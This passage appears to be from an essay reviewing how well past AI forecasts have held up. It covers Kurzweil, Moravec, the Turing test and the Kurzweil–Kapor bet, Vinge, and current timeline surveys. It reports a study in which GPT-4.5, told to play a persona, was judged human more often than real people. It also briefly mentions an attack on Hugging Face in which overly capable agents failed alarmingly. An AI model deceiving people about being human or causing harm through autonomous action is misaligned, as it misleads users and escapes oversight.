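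Some readers of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil was right about everything except the timing. His predictions might all be ten years too early, so most of the 2019 list should be true in 2029. Or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, so most of the list should be true in 2039. Anyone can test these hypotheses by giving the old lists to new volunteers. No comparable panel seems to have reassessed the 2009 list yet, so the claim that it had mostly come true by 2019 is based on people's impressions.

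Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. The volunteers judged this false for 2019. It became true for many people in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic, then stopped being true when schools and offices reopened. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person. Forecasters who look only at what machines can do will tend to miss such preferences.

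### Robots before reason

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec divided the path he expected robots to take, which followed animal evolution, into four generations:

| Generation | Comparable animal | Computing power, in MIPS | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from reward and punishment |
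| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse actions in a simulation before trying them |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Reason and generalise |

Moravec's article dates only the robots with lizard-level intelligence (2010) and human-level intelligence (2040). His book *Robot* spaces the generations ten years apart, which puts mouse-level robots in 2020 and monkey-level robots in 2030.

Ordinary desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS before 2010, in time for Moravec's prediction, but no robot on sale that year could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He was closer when he imagined a single-purpose machine, a vacuum cleaner for about $1,000 that would learn its way around a home, fit under the furniture and return to its dock to recharge and empty itself. In 2018 iRobot began selling one that did all this for $949.

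He was also right about why robots failed. Customers returned machines that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs, and he concluded that a robot would have to run for six months without serious trouble before it would sell. Getting from a good demonstration to that level of reliability has taken much longer than he expected. In 1995 a car from his institute drove itself for more than 95 per cent of a trip across America, but it took another 25 years before the public could ride in a car without a driver.

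Industrial robots are now common, though many are not the kind he had in mind. He counted about 10,000 mobile robots at work worldwide in 1999. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had put a million robots into its warehouses. Most of these carry shelves in areas closed to people and navigate by markers on the floor, much as factory robots did in the 1990s. General-purpose household robots have been slower to arrive. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have staff steer the robot remotely through chores it could not yet do.

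Meanwhile, machines learned to reason in words, which Moravec had expected to come last. He thought that reasoning programs would descend from theorem provers and expert systems, and that engineers would add them to robots that already understood the physical world. Instead, language models wrote essays and solved mathematical problems without having a body. Moravec's own article contains a good argument for expecting this. He pointed out that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting recognition and movement, whereas abstract calculation is so recent that people do it very badly, and that computers had therefore overtaken us in arithmetic first. He seems to have treated arithmetic as a special case, but reasoning in words followed the same pattern.

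The order probably has two other causes. The internet supplied a huge amount of text to learn from, but no comparable record exists of how it feels to pick up a cup. A language model is also useful even when it makes mistakes, because someone can read the answer and try again, but a robot that drops one plate in fifty is not much help in a kitchen.

Moravec said that if his main assumption was mistaken, robots would still lack some animal or human skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. In August 2025 Nvidia began selling a $3,499 computer for robots that performs about 2×10^15 operations per second at very low precision, twenty times his figure for the human brain. A robot with this computer still can't do everything a mouse can, but engineers have had it for little more than a year, so it is too early to conclude that robots will always lack some skill.

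### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. No program was known to have done this by 2000.

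In June 2014, Warwick's university announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and non-native English excused many odd answers. Kurzweil called the announcement a sign that "the era of premature announcements" had begun, although he could have welcomed it as early support for his forecast.

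Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a better experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, judges chose it over the real human 73 per cent of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was chosen 56 per cent of the time. Without them, both models were chosen well under half the time.

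The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements into questions. It won 23 per cent of the time, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o without a persona. A program that understands nothing can therefore get fairly near Turing's 30 per cent, which suggests that his threshold was too low or his time limit too short.

Researchers have continued to vary the test. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), more than 3,800 people each made a single judgement about written answers, some by humans and some by GPT-4 or GPT-5. The same models also acted as judges. This design helps show what gives a machine away, but judges can't ask follow-up questions when an answer seems suspicious. In *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) wrote in *The Week* that two advanced models had now convinced people they were human. Whether that counts as passing depends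 on which rules one uses.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and he wrote down his own rules for the test. Kapor thought a machine would lack the experience and emotions needed to pass for a person. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity.

The test in the bet is much harder than any that machines have passed so far. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure:

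- Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, by typed messages. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
- The candidates may lie about their lives, so the computer can invent a childhood.
- To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

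A committee of three settles the details, with one member from each side and one in between. Kurzweil also required that the human participants have no machine enhancements and be no more intelligent than people were in 2001, in case people had begun merging with computers by then.

Each session has at least three trials, but the rules do not make clear whether the computer has to pass all of them, most of them or just one. If a computer had a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge, and the judges decided independently, it would fool at least two of three judges in about 22 per cent of trials, but it would do so at least once in three trials about 52 per cent of the time. The ranking would make passing harder. The committee would do well to settle how many trials the computer must pass before anyone knows the result.

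Most forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win. By August 2025, 525 people had answered its question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and they put the chance at 85 per cent. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that Kurzweil still predicted 2029 and thought the date might be conservative.

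If Kurzweil wins his bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, he will have been right about the date, but passing may show less than he once thought. He took the test as a measure of human-level intelligence. In 2025, judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people, though it was playing a part and was far less capable than the models of 2026. Developers also have little reason to build a machine to pass the test, since most customers want an assistant that knows more than a person and doesn't pretend to be one. A computer that can do research none of the judges could follow might therefore fail in 2029 because it makes too few spelling mistakes to seem human.

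### Which forecasts people remember

People tend to hear about forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong. When the Long Bets Foundation, which runs the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, was starting, Wired complained that people mostly remember the few correct forecasts, because the forecasters want the credit. Public bets were meant to fix this by recording the terms in advance.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong. One entry is a 1970 prediction, attributed to Marvin Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation comes from an article in *Life* magazine, but Muehlhauser found that Minsky had strongly denied saying it. Other researchers complained that the same article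 described a robot doing things it had never done.

The archive also quotes Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Muehlhauser found the original passage less extreme than the quotation. Simon expected people to keep jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. He was still wrong about what machines would be technically able to do by then.

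A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a more balanced picture of the time, because it includes people who weren't famous for their forecasts. Of those surveyed, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. A majority therefore expected such machines by about 2022, which was too early, but by much less than the best-known quotations would suggest.

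Forecasters can also misremember their own predictions. In 2004, Moravec recalled his forecast of a $1,000 computer by 2030 as a $10,000 computer by "about 2020 or 2030". This makes little difference to his score, but it is a good reason to use the original text.

Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012, and again in 2014, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions about when AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* points out that their data contained several people more than once. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, among others, were each classed at least once as relying on expert authority and at least once as not. This overlap could itself explain why the two groups' predictions were similar, so the comparison can't establish the finding, though it may still be true.

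### Signs that the singularity is not coming

Vinge took the possibility of being wrong more seriously than most. In February 2007 he gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe. But he wanted to know what people would see if it wasn't coming, and he thought the most likely reason would be that nobody ever learned to write the software.

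In that case, programming would remain a job for human engineers. Larger and larger software projects would fail, some so badly that money couldn't hide it, and attempts to automate whole systems would end in disaster. Customers would stop buying faster computers because they couldn't do anything useful with them. Manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would falter well before reaching any physical limit. People would have wonderful entertainment and enormous databases, but would remember the period as an "Age of Failed Dreams".

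This is a better test than the one in his 1993 paper because it describes a chain of events step by step, whereas the paper mentioned only a levelling off of hardware. Almost none of it has happened so far. AI systems write a large part of the code at the companies that develop them, and demand for their chips is so strong that Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year. The only item that looks familiar is that large automated systems have begun to fail in alarming ways, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, but they failed because the agents were too capable rather than because the software didn't work.

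The evidence counts against the particular failure that Vinge described, but it doesn't show that the singularity is on its way. A war, which he discussed in the same talk, could still stop progress, and so could impatient investors or government intervention. Customers might also keep buying chips for years in the hope of returns that never come, and no one could use his list to distinguish that from success until the money ran out.

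### Forecasts for the years to 2030

Forecasters today disagree about as much as those of the 1990s did, although they have far more evidence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the latest results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a good forecasting record. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the experienced forecasters' is 2047. The experts' figures together suggest roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and presumably a much smaller one by the end of Vinge's window.

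Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. In July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900 forecasters).

The two groups are forecasting different things. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus requires a system to pass a set of specific tests. But the difference in definitions doesn't easily explain an 18-year gap, because Metaculus's is stricter in one respect. Its general AI must also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so the forecasters think the skill Moravec expected first will arrive soon too.

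The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts most publicly. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. By the end of 2025 they had moved the date when they expected programming to be fully automated to around the early 2030s. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, much faster than the long-run average, which points to earlier dates again.

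If that pace continued from the 16 hours METR measured in spring 2026, then by the end of 2029 AI systems would complete tasks that take a person between 8 and 19 working years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert must expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that long, well-defined tasks are a poor guide to most professional work. The second view is quite reasonable, given how little of METR's evidence comes from outside software. But the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
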